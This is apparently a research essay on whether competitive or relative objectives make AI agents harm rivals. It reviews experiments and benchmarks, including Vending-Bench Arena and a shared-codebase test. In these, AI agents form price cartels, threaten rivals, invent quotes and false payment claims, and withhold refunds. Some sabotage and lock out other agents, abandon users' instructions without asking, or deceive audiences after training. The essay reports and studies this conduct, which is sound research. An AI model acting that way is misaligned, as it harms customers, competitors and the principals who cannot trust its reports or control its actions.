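To train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, OpenAI subtracted the full average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes rewards for winning, collecting gold and experience, staying healthy and destroying buildings. When an enemy collected 100 gold, it gained 0.6 and each of its five opponents lost 0.12. Keeping 100 gold from an enemy was therefore worth 0.6 to the opposing team as a whole, as much as collecting 100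 gold.

Individual values in such a reward can be misleading. The developers gave killing an enemy hero a value of −0.6 to reduce the total reward for a kill, which also brought a great deal of gold and experience, and not to discourage attacks. The victim also lost 1 point for dying, which the subtraction turned into a gain of 0.2 for each of its opponents.

OpenAI Five trained through self-play, without selection within a population. One network controlled all the heroes, playing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. Berner and colleagues also trained a version only on the result of the game, which learned more slowly but still regularly beat a scripted opponent. This reward was relative too, since only one team can win. They don't report a run that kept the detailed rewards but didn't subtract the opposing team's average reward, which would be needed to find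 out how the subtraction affected the agents' behaviour.

### Two traders that both lost

The trading experiment comes closer to costly escalation. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis*, Bao and Liu (2019) simulated two agents that each had to sell half a million shares within 60 days. Heavy selling lowers the price for both, so an agent normally does better by spreading out its sales. Bao and Liu measured each agent's shortfall, the money it loses because both agents' trades push the price down.

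In this market, the two agents had about the same total shortfall whether their rewards were independent or they shared the average. In a third, competitive version, the agent with the higher reward kept it, while the other received its own reward minus the leader's. The total shortfall roughly doubled, and both agents did worse than with independent rewards.

After 1,500 rounds of training, both agents were selling efficiently, with low and roughly equal shortfalls. Over the next 500 rounds, one learned to outperform the other, and the total shortfall rose sharply. When training ended after 10,000 rounds, one agent was selling all its shares on the first day.

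This reward is more extreme than a simple difference. If the agents would earn 0.60 and 0.50, the leader keeps 0.60 and the other gets −0.10. If the second agent then improves to 0.61, it keeps the full 0.61. Its reward rises by 0.71 for an improvement of 0.11, and most of that rise comes from overtaking the leader. We therefore can't infer from the doubled loss what a plain α of 1 would have done, and a reward that jumps like this may be hard to learn from. Bao and Liu mention no repeated runs, and even their best agents had shortfalls about 20% above the theoretical minimum.

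In a further test, Bao and Liu trained an agent with the independent reward against a competitor that sold the same amount every day. Alone in the market, the agent would have taken about 20 days to sell its shares. With the competitor present, it sold everything within two days. They interpreted this as the agent leaving the competitor to bear the cost of the falling price. So an agent can rush to sell at a rival's expense even when its reward doesn't compare their results.

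### Fighting over apples with absolute rewards

The best-known example of such behaviour comes from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a 2017 paper by Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay, and each agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it picks. An agent can also fire a beam at its opponent. Hits earn no reward, but two of them remove the opponent from the game for a while.

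The agents rarely fired at each other when apples grew back quickly, but learned to fire often when apples were scarce. They were also more aggressive when a hit removed the opponent for longer and when they had larger networks. Leibo and colleagues thought network size mattered because aiming at a moving opponent is harder to learn than collecting apples.

When apples are scarce, an agent rewarded only for collecting them can gain by attacking its opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can pick one apple per second and takes two seconds to hit its opponent, which removes the opponent for 20 seconds. If apples are plentiful, the agent loses 2 apples by attacking and gains nothing. If only one apple grows every two seconds and the agents share them equally, it loses at most half an apple and gains 5.

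The game with plentiful apples would be a good test of relative rewards. The attacker gives up 2 apples and deprives the opponent of 20, so an agent with α above 0.1 should fire, while an agent with an absolute reward should not. Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of apples, not the reward. Running the same game with both rewards would keep everything else fixed. It would also distinguish attacks from ordinary play, because an agent can do well at picking apples without ever firing.

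### Tournaments between programs written by language models

Recent tournaments have moved from agents that learn a game to language models that write programs to play it. In CodeClash, a benchmark from 2025, language models revise their programs between rounds of competition. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model repeatedly wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. Each new program had to beat the earlier ones. Over many rounds, the programs performed better against human-written opponents they had not faced, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour.

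These measures capture strength in competition and can't easily be used to measure willingness to harm. A Core War program that never attacks is usually just a weak player, so a high rate of attack in that game is little evidence of what the language model would write if its program could score as well by leaving the others alone.

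## Language-model agents in competition, with and without instructions to win

Language models can also compete directly, by arguing, trading or working on the same computer. Researchers can change an agent's objective by rewriting a sentence in its prompt. But a prompt determines behaviour less strictly than a reward does, because a model told to beat its rivals may still give weight to honesty, the law or the rest of its instructions. How an agent behaves therefore depends on the model as well as the objective. The experiments in this section do not train the models further, unlike *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), in which El and Zou trained models to win over audiences.

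### A debate that only one agent survives

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of that year (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) debate a task. In each round, the agents read the earlier proposals and simultaneously wrote new ones. In the competitive version, the researchers told the agents that this was a zero-sum game with one winner, that an agent could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and that the loser would get nothing and disappear from the platform. They also told each agent that its first priority was to complete the task. For comparison, the same models also debated without the competitive instructions.

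The agents did three tasks: difficult search questions with a definite answer, research proposals, and short persuasive essays. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about its own merits, and aggressiveness towards others. The researchers call the average of these four ratings over-competition. They also scored quality from 0 to 1, using the share of correct answers for the search questions and the accuracy of factual claims for the proposals and essays.

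| Task | Version | Over-competition | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Ordinary debate | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| | Competitive | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | Competitive, with a fair judge | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary debate | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | Competitive | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| | Competitive, with a fair judge | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| | Competitive | 1.18 | 0.26 |
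| | Competitive, with a fair judge | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The competitive instructions had a large effect on proposals and essays. On search questions, the ratings stayed low and accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Agents writing essays also drifted off topic in 81% of cases, up from 15%, although those writing research proposals drifted a little less than before.

Ma and colleagues think the effect was larger on subjective tasks because the agents had no correct answer to converge on. This makes sense, since an agent gains little by calling its answer groundbreaking when an evaluator can check it. An evaluator choosing between essays has less to judge by, so boasting and disparagement might work.

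Much of the measured behaviour was not aimed at rivals. In the research proposals, exaggeration had the highest rating, at 2.62. Aggressiveness rose from 0.06 to 1.59, but that rating covered describing another agent's ideas as incomplete or inferior as well as insulting the agent. A debater can hardly argue that its own proposal is the best without criticising the others' ideas to some extent.

After each round, the fair judge scored every proposal on fixed criteria such as feasibility and novelty and advised on how to improve it. Over-competition fell by 40% on essays and by about half on proposals, even though the agents still expected only one of them to survive. So the same relative objective produced much less hostile language when the agents got regular feedback on the work itself. However, accuracy on search questions fell by half. The researchers suggest that the judge's comments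 discouraged the speculative guesses that such questions sometimes need.

A biased judge, which praised one agent whatever it wrote, led to more flattery. In another version, the agents eliminated one another by voting on whose proposal was worst. Hostile language in the proposals fell about as much as it did with the fair judge. But a vote harms a rival more directly than an insult does, and the agents increasingly used their votes to protect themselves. On the same scale from 0 to 4, voting against an opponent for self-protection rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third on the essay task, and from 0.04 to 0.48 on the research proposal task.

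After the debates, the researchers told each model in one interview that it had won and in another that it had lost, and asked why it had competed so hard. o3 blamed the rules 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. The models' own explanations are therefore poor evidence of whether they competed hard because of the rules or because of some liking for conflict.

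The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a relative objective, because the competitive instructions introduced a single winner, an evaluator to impress and a threat of removal all at once. An agent that expected to be removed for falling below a fixed standard might also exaggerate its merits, even though its objective would be absolute.

### What agents in Vending-Bench Arena are told to do

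Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, gives agents more ways to help and harm one another. Each agent starts with $500 and usually faces three rivals at the same location. It buys stock from suppliers, sets its own prices, and can see what the rivals charge and how much they have left. Agents can also email one another and transfer money or goods. An agent that fails to pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row is eliminated.

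Andon Labs, which runs the test, has varied the objective it gives agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reproduces an explicitly relative prompt. It told agents to outperform their competitors and "maximize your profits relative to theirs", and warned that only the most profitable would continue operating after a year, while the others would be shut down. Andon Labs has also used an absolute objective that does little to encourage restraint, telling agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their own bank balance after a year.

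The relative prompt combines objectives that can conflict. Suppose an agent has $7,000, its two rivals have $5,000 and $3,000, and it can spend $100 to destroy $300 of the second-placed agent's money. An agent maximising relative profit should do this, because it would raise its lead over the rivals' average by $50, but an agent that only wants to finish first should not, because it already leads by $2,000. The prompt doesn't specify which objective the agent should follow, or how many agents will continue.

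Andon Labs tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview against Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found it substantially more aggressive than either. It turned one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had not billed it for. Neither of the other models did anything like this.

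All three models were in the same competition under the same kind of instruction, so the objective alone can't explain why one behaved worse. The conduct also didn't require a relative objective, because a seller that controls a rival's prices can win customers from it, and a free shipment raises the seller's own profit at the expense of a supplier outside the contest. Anthropic says it could not provide the final model for this test and expected it to behave at least modestly better.

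Futurism reported that another model in the Arena, Opus 4.6, also formed a price cartel and steered rivals to expensive suppliers. Giving a rival bad supplier advice takes only an email and could raise its costs for months. This would directly improve the sender's relative score, but it could also increase the sender's own profit if the rival had to charge more and lost customers.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). It also behaved better in most respects. Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers when negotiating and paid none of the refunds customers requested, while GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and paid every refund. Although GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels, its result shows that an agent can win this contest without most of the misconduct, so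 a strong incentive to come first need not produce it.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, after a change in its training, the model earned less than its predecessor but showed less misconduct. Some of the old tactics returned with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to propose price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, as Mythos Preview had done. These comparisons between models, often based on a few striking episodes, give little idea of how much any one model's behavior would change if Andon Labs replaced the relative instruction with an absolute one.

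### The July 2026 round

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the Arena. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms concealed which model ran each machine.

Several press reports wrongly named Opus 5 the winner of the contest. Vending Times gave it the highest average balance, $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presented the same figure as the result of competitive operation. That figure is Opus 5's average in the single-player test. In the contest, Opus 5 came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose lead of about $400 in one round is too small to show that it is generally the better competitor.

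GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks all the agents were buying at $1.50, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026). Once the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

The one-cent price cut would make sense for an agent trying only to maximize its own profit, as well as for one trying to beat its rivals. Suppose 90 customers a day divide equally between the three machines when prices are equal. At $2.15, each agent sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If the cut draws ten customers from each rival, GPT-5.6 Sol sells 50 bottles at a margin of 64 cents and makes $32. Its profit rises by $12.50 and each rival's falls by $6.50, so the cut serves both an absolute and a relative objective.

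The price floor itself is more informative about the agents' objectives. If every agent kept to it and gained equally, none would pull ahead, so an agent that cared only about its lead would have a reason to propose it only if it expected to break the agreement or gain more than the others. An agent that cared about its own profit would have a reason to propose it either way. Lasting collusion is therefore some evidence that agents are pursuing their own profit even in a contest, while collusion followed by a quick betrayal fits both objectives.

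### Misconduct in 2,583 emails

The largest study of the Arena is *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 simulated years with 13 models. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim, or a proposal to coordinate prices or otherwise collude against customers. A language model classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records.

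The agents' objective in these runs is not entirely clear. Li and colleagues say the agents were told to run their business profitably and were scored individually on profit, which suggests an absolute objective. They checked the stored instructions for words about deception and collusion and found none, but that check would not have caught an instruction to outperform competitors, like the one in the Mythos Preview test. The results are therefore good evidence that misconduct can arise without instructions to deceive or collude, but weaker evidence that it can arise without instructions to win.

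About 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, with an error range of 8.9% to 16.6%. Every run contained at least one misaligned email. When the researchers repeated the analysis with classifiers from two other companies, they got 11.5% and 10.4%, so the figure doesn't depend much on the choice of classifier.

About 65% of these emails contained false factual claims, 21% involved collusion, and the remaining 14% or so involved manipulation and threats. Most were not attacks on rivals, and collusion helps the rivals that take part and harms their customers.

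It is also hard to tell how many of the false claims were lies. Most concerned past events, such as whether the agent had made a payment. In all 137 false payment claims, the agent had looked at its bank records earlier, and in 73% of cases within the previous simulated day. So the agents had the information but failed to use it, or chose not to. The main classifier could check summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the false-claim emails, and it confirmed an intention to mislead in none of them. However, the same audit found 69 other emails that looked harmless even though the agent's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something.

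The strongest pattern was that agents tended to answer misaligned emails with misaligned emails. If any of the last five emails an agent had received from a rival was misaligned, the odds that its next email to that rival was misaligned were 1.65 times higher. For an agent that would otherwise send such emails 12.6% of the time, this means about 19%. When Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the odds were still 1.42 times higher. They don't claim that one email caused the next, since a dispute over a missing delivery could lead both sides to send misaligned emails. But if the effect is causal, one misaligned email could start an exchange of them between agents that aren't trying to beat each other.

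Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for their run also had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email. This finding is less certain, because the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31 with the other two classifiers, and neither of those results rules out there being no effect. An agent short of stock may mislead a rival to get supplies, or it may check its facts less carefully when busy, and either could happen under an absolute objective.

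The odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 days, perhaps because the agents tested one another early on and then settled into a routine. Li and colleagues had expected more misconduct towards the end of the year, when rivals have less time to retaliate. That pattern would be natural for agents trying to finish ahead, like Diplomacy players who turn on an ally just before the final count.

The researchers also found no link between misconduct and a model's rank by single-player earnings, and so no sign that the better vendors got ahead by sending more misleading emails. That comparison included only 12 models, so a modest link could easily have gone undetected. Stronger models also did not single out weaker ones.

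### Fighting over one codebase

Agents can also come into serious conflict when nobody ranks them, as in the codebase experiment that Anderson recounts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes it in more detail. Three copies of the same model, each assigned a different programming language, worked from their own machines on a program on a shared server. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

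If an agent gets a reward of 1 when the finished program is in its language and 0 otherwise, it fails whenever another agent succeeds. It therefore has a reason to interfere with the others even when α = 0, as the agents in Gathering did when apples were scarce.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They stopped one another's programs, cut off one another's access, and disguised their own software so that the others would leave it alone. The program could become unusable while the agents kept replacing one another's versions. One Mythos Preview agent weighed this risk against the harm of locking out what might be real colleagues.

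The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended either with one agent taking control by force or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In successful truces, agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions rather than being hostile. They often apologised, removed their harmful software and asked for a human to intervene.

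The 98% figure doesn't rule out frequent fighting among Mythos 5 agents. In some runs, one agent locked the others out, then later reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that its most capable models often took such forceful steps before settling. A later truce or apology would do little for an owner whose work had already been lost.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed test they devised themselves. They agreed that the agent whose language ran the program fastest would keep the codebase. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The Rust agent won, and the ranking ended the conflict because the others accepted it. But the losers abandoned their users' instructions without asking them, so the truce was not necessarily what all the principals would have chosen.

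Agents that could no longer win would be worth studying separately. Once an agent's own version has no chance, it gains nothing by sabotaging the winner's version if its objective is absolute. It does gain if its objective is relative, because destroying the only successful version lowers its rivals' average from 0.5 to 0. In some runs, agents gave up and refused to escalate further, which fits an absolute objective, but they may have stopped because they thought further sabotage was wrong.

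### Other conflicts over shared resources

Agents can come into conflict even when their instructions are compatible. In another case, Mythos 5 agents that were sharing a directory by mistake stopped one another's processes, although no one had ranked them or given them opposing goals. Separate directories would probably have prevented this, but changing the agents' scoring would not have removed the cause.

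Anthropic saw a less personal kind of escalation when agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent could improve its own chance by sending requests more often, even if it didn't care how the others did, but together they overwhelmed the system they all needed.

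In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly choose whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station, and varied its capacity from one to six agents. Agents that used the resource gained a point if demand stayed within capacity and lost one if it didn't, and the reverse applied to those that held back. The scoring did not reward agents for finishing ahead of the others.

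When the resource had capacity for fewer than about half the agents, a varied group that adapted to its results overloaded it more often than agents that decided at random. With more capacity, the varied group overloaded it less often. This is partly because Johnson matched the random agents' chances to the capacity, which the adapting agents didn't know. The adapting agents used very small language models to predict demand, and separate code turned the predictions into choices. They could overload the resource but had no way to attack anyone, so the experiment is about poor coordination rather than willingness to harm. It does show that an experiment with shared resources could give opposite results depending on how scarce the resources are.

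### How to isolate the effect of a relative objective

In these experiments, the instruction, the shared resource and the model's default tendencies can all produce similar behaviour. To separate these causes, researchers could vary the instruction and the resource independently, and then give the agents a way to harm a rival without gaining any money.

Suppose researchers put agents in pairs and have each agent run a vending machine for a simulated month. In half the pairs, they tell each agent to finish with as much money as possible. In the other half, they tell each agent to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. Within each half, some pairs sell on the same street and others in different cities. The two agents in each pair can email each other. After the last sale, each agent may secretly pay $10 to destroy $30 of the other's balance. Destroying the money can't win customers,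 deter an attack or build a reputation, because the simulation is over.

| Instruction | Market | Gain from sending the rival to an expensive supplier | Gain from paying $10 to destroy $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own balance | Shared | Possible, if customers switch | −10 |
| Maximise own balance | Separate | None | −10 |
| Maximise lead | Shared | Yes | +20 |
| Maximise lead | Separate | Yes | +20 |

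If agents pay the $10 when told to maximise their lead but not when told to maximise their balance, the relative instruction causes the payment. If agents told to maximise their balance give bad advice only on a shared street, competition for customers causes the bad advice. An agent that pays the $10 when told to maximise its own balance may be spiteful, but it may also have misunderstood or be in the habit of using every option on offer. Offering some agents a $10 payment that has no effect would help to distinguish these explanations.

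Researchers could estimate α, the weight an agent puts on a rival's loss, by varying the price of destroying the rival's money. An agent that will pay $10 but not $20 to destroy $30 has an α between one third and two thirds. This method doesn't require reading α directly from the language model, and it could show whether a model told to maximise its lead follows that instruction fully or only in part.

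Agents told to finish first need a separate group from agents told to maximise their lead. An agent trying to finish first should pay $10 if it is $15 behind, because it would end $5 ahead, but should keep the money if it is $50 behind, because it would still lose. Combining the two instructions, as the Mythos Preview prompt did, would make their effects harder to tell apart.

The researchers would also need to keep the stakes the same. Losers faced the threat of removal in both the Hunger Game Debate and the Mythos Preview test. To isolate the effect of that threat, researchers could tell some agents that any agent finishing with less than $2,000 will be shut down, and tell others that the agent finishing with less money will be shut down. Both groups would face the same kind of penalty, but only the second could escape it by harming a rival.

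Some agents might treat the simulation as a game in which ruthless play is acceptable. Anthropic reports that in separate tests by outside evaluators, Mythos Preview correctly distinguished records of real use from records of evaluations 78% of the time. Researchers could test the same choices in a more realistic business task, though they would still have to be careful about applying the results to real markets.

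The number of separate runs matters more than the number of emails. Agents in the same run influence one another, which is partly why Li and colleagues had such a wide margin of error despite collecting 2,583 emails from 20 runs. But long runs use many tokens, the units of text a model processes. According to TechFeed, one year in the single-player test takes 60 to 100 million. With 50 pairs in each of the four groups, a full year would take at least 24 billion. A month-long market, or even a single decision at the end of a prepared history, would use far fewer and still offer the choice that matters.

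Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Ma and colleagues compared competitive instructions with ordinary ones, but didn't give agents a costly way to harm a rival. Li and colleagues compared shared and separate markets for 12 models, which earned an average of $1,447 in the shared market, called the Arena, and $3,076 alone. This comparison measures the effect of competition on profits, which would fall even if every agent behaved perfectly. The agents in separate markets also had no rivals to mislead.

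The codebase experiment could also vary the instruction and the resource separately. Researchers could give each agent its own copy of the program and access to the other agents' copies, though no agent would need to change another's copy to do its work. They could tell agents in some groups just to complete the conversion and agents in other groups to finish before the rest. If sabotage appeared only in the groups told to finish first, that would be much clearer evidence that ranking the agents had caused it.

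## Whether competitive training leaves a lasting willingness to harm

An owner can delete an instruction to beat rivals from an agent's prompt, but training is harder to undo because it changes the model itself. Suppose a developer trains seller A to maximize its lead over seller B, so that A learns to sabotage B, and then sells A to a shopkeeper who only wants it to make money. Will A stop now that each act of sabotage loses the shopkeeper 1 and gains nothing?

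Macé and colleagues worry that an agent like A might not. Applied to competitive training, their argument needs five premises.

1. Some training rewards agents for harming their rivals.
2. An agent trained this way comes to value the harm itself, and doesn't just learn that harm is a good move in that game.
3. It still values harm in settings where harm doesn't pay.
4. Later training doesn't remove this preference.
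5. Agents with the preference are more likely to end up in costly conflict.

A reader who gives each of the five premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 17%. The chance of spite from any source is higher, because agents can also become spiteful in ways that don't involve competition.

### Four routes to spite

A relative objective rewards sabotage when the two sellers can reach each other, but actual training often gives agents less opportunity for it. A Pong player can harm its opponent only by playing well, and a language model's isolated attempts at a task can't harm one another. Macé and colleagues don't claim to know how common harmful training will be. They say they would revise their view of the problem's importance if it became clearer whether developers will select agents on relative performance or train them in environments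 that favour spite.

They describe four ways an agent could become spiteful. The most direct is that when developers keep the highest scorer, a preference for harm is a good proxy for reward. Another is that spite works as a commitment, because others may give way to an agent they expect to fight even at a loss. This helps most in games like Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The surer one driver is that the other will keep going, the more it gains by swerving.

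Macé and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in economists' models of how preferences evolve, selection doesn't favour caring about other players' results if nobody can observe that an agent does so. A taste for conflict can't deter other players if they don't know about it. The commitment route therefore matters most if agents can inspect one another or learn about one another from past conflicts.

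The other two routes don't require competition between agents in training, so a developer who removed every relative objective would still have to deal with them. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up their habit of retaliating even when it doesn't benefit them. An agent may also learn a useful behavior and take it too far, for example when punishment that began as a deterrent turns into disproportionate revenge.

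According to Macé and colleagues, people rarely want to seriously harm others unconditionally, but the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere, and hostility to outsiders is more common than general malice. If selection among competing models works as human evolution may have done, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, it therefore seems more likely to produce an agent that retaliates too harshly than one that harms others indiscriminately.

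### Harm as a move and harm as an aim

A developer can't tell from the reward alone why seller A sabotages B. A gets the same 2 points whether its goal is to raise its own score or to make B lose.

Developers train a general-purpose agent on many tasks, and in most of them harming others earns nothing, which is one reason to doubt that A wants B to lose. Suppose half of A's training tasks score its lead over B and half score its own earnings. If A always sabotages B, it gains 2 on each task that scores its lead and loses 1 on each of the others, for an average gain of 0.5. If it checks which score applies and sabotages B only when its lead is scored, it gains an average of 1. Training should therefore favour the agent that checks, provided that it can tell the tasks apart.

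Training corrects only the mistakes that agents make during training. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to cooperate under a grim-trigger threat, where one defection ends cooperation for good. If neither agent ever defects, neither carries out its threat, so the reward is the same whether the planned punishment is mild or ruinous. They add that a network may learn a simple wish to punish wrongdoers more easily than a calculation of how much punishment is needed to deter them.

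Human revenge shows a similar pattern. In the cited research, people in economic games punish partners they know they will never meet again, and judge a punishment more by whether it fits the offence than by whether it will prevent another. People may have acquired the urge to retaliate because it deterred attacks, but the urge persists even when there is nothing to deter.

Whether neural networks would do the same is an empirical question. Macé and colleagues would take the argument less seriously if networks trained extensively in partly competitive games did not learn aims that depend on whether other agents get what they want. An agent can win at Core War or Pong without representing its opponent as wanting anything.

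### Agents that want a high score

An agent could also come out of competitive training wanting a high score, whatever the score measures. It would sabotage B when the score measured its lead over B and stop when the score measured only its own earnings. This agent wouldn't be spiteful, because it would care about B's result only as far as that result affected its score.

It might still harm rivals when it doesn't know how it is being scored. Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that its score is its lead over B, and that otherwise its score is its own earnings. Its expected score is then

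own payoff − q × rival's payoff

This is the earlier formula with q in place of α, so A will give up 1 to destroy 3 whenever q is above one third. An agent trained in thousands of contests may harm a rival when nobody is comparing them, only because it guesses that somebody is. Unlike a spiteful agent, it would stop if its owner could convince it that only its own earnings counted.

Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how it would be graded, although this appeared to have modest effects on its behaviour. When the model turned down unethical deals in the vending-machine simulation, Andon Labs thought it usually did so to avoid bad consequences. In one case it declined to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often gave ethical reasons. An agent that refrains from harm only because it expects a penalty may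 cause harm when it doesn't expect one.

In the attack on Hugging Face, agents did serious harm without trying to beat one another. They shared exploits with their peers and attacked an outside company, as one would expect of reward-seekers whose scores don't depend on each other. Anderson cites the attack as a case where strong reward-seeking was dangerous even though the agents may not have had the same goal in other contexts.

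Two reward-seekers might cooperate even in a zero-sum game if together they could alter the program to record a win for both. A spiteful agent would be less willing to do this because it wants its rival to lose.

### Whether the effects spread beyond the training task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with unrequested security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect didn't appear when the training prompts explained that the flawed code was for a computer-security class. This suggests that the apparent reason for an action affects how far the behaviour generalises. Training a model to sabotage opponents in what is plainly a game may therefore affect its behaviour elsewhere less than training it to cheat customers.

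The best-known experiment on training language models to compete, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. An audience of twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred.

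El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. In the text-feedback method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for deception and other harms. The table gives results for the text-feedback method. A score of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

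| Task | Model | Audience choices won against the original | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also rose.

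The effect varies widely. If each figure comes from one message per test item, Qwen's deceptive posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is hard to attribute to chance. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27, and its deceptive posts fell from about 80 to 57 while its popularity increased.

El and Zou's abstract pairs figures from different training methods and models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from rejection fine-tuning with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen. The gains in sales and votes are percentage points above an even split of the audience's choices, so they do not mean that a shop would sell 6.3% more. They may still carry over to people, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

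The harm in these experiments fell on buyers, voters and readers. A message could affect its competitor only by being more popular. Some campaign statements attacked "the radical progressive left", but this was not an attack on the rival, because the competing statement supported the same candidate. A model trained to make as many sales as possible, without being compared to a competitor, might learn to make the same false claims. El and Zou also tested the models only on new items from the three tasks they had trained on. Their results are therefore reasonable evidence that training for an audience's approval can make a model less honest, but they provide little evidence about whether a model trained to compete would harm rivals elsewhere.

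Self-play on zero-sum games is closer to the kind of training in the argument about spite. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes a language model that played itself at tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and then did better on mathematics and reasoning tests. So what a model learns from zero-sum games can carry over to quite different tasks. But better reasoning could make the model more or less cooperative, and mathematics scores don't measure that effect.

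Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on the apple-gathering game with plentiful apples, where only a relative objective gives an agent a reason to attack. One copy would be rewarded for its lead and the other for the apples it gathered. Researchers could then compare these copies with a third that had not had this training, using unrelated tasks such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma or an offer to pay $10 to destroy $30 of another agent's money. If the copy rewarded for its lead paid more often despite being told to maximise its own money, that would be good evidence that the willingness to harm had carried over.

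### What changed in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's commercial models provide some evidence from larger-scale training. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, and found that this inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. It removed that training for Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs then tested.

In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less often than earlier models, and frequently threatened to start a price war if others broke the agreed price. It stopped lying about refunds and no longer used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anderson's claim that it no longer lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals or refused refunds in the Arena is therefore too strong. Anthropic's account concerns Vending-Bench 2, the version without competitors.

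The change also made Opus 4.8 easier to exploit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. The removed training had apparently taught useful suspicion as well as misconduct.

Anthropic's finding is good evidence that training can make a model behave worse towards other agents, but it doesn't show that a relative objective was responsible. Anthropic hasn't described the rewards in detail, and an agent can learn business skills and resistance to fraud from a reward based only on its own profit.

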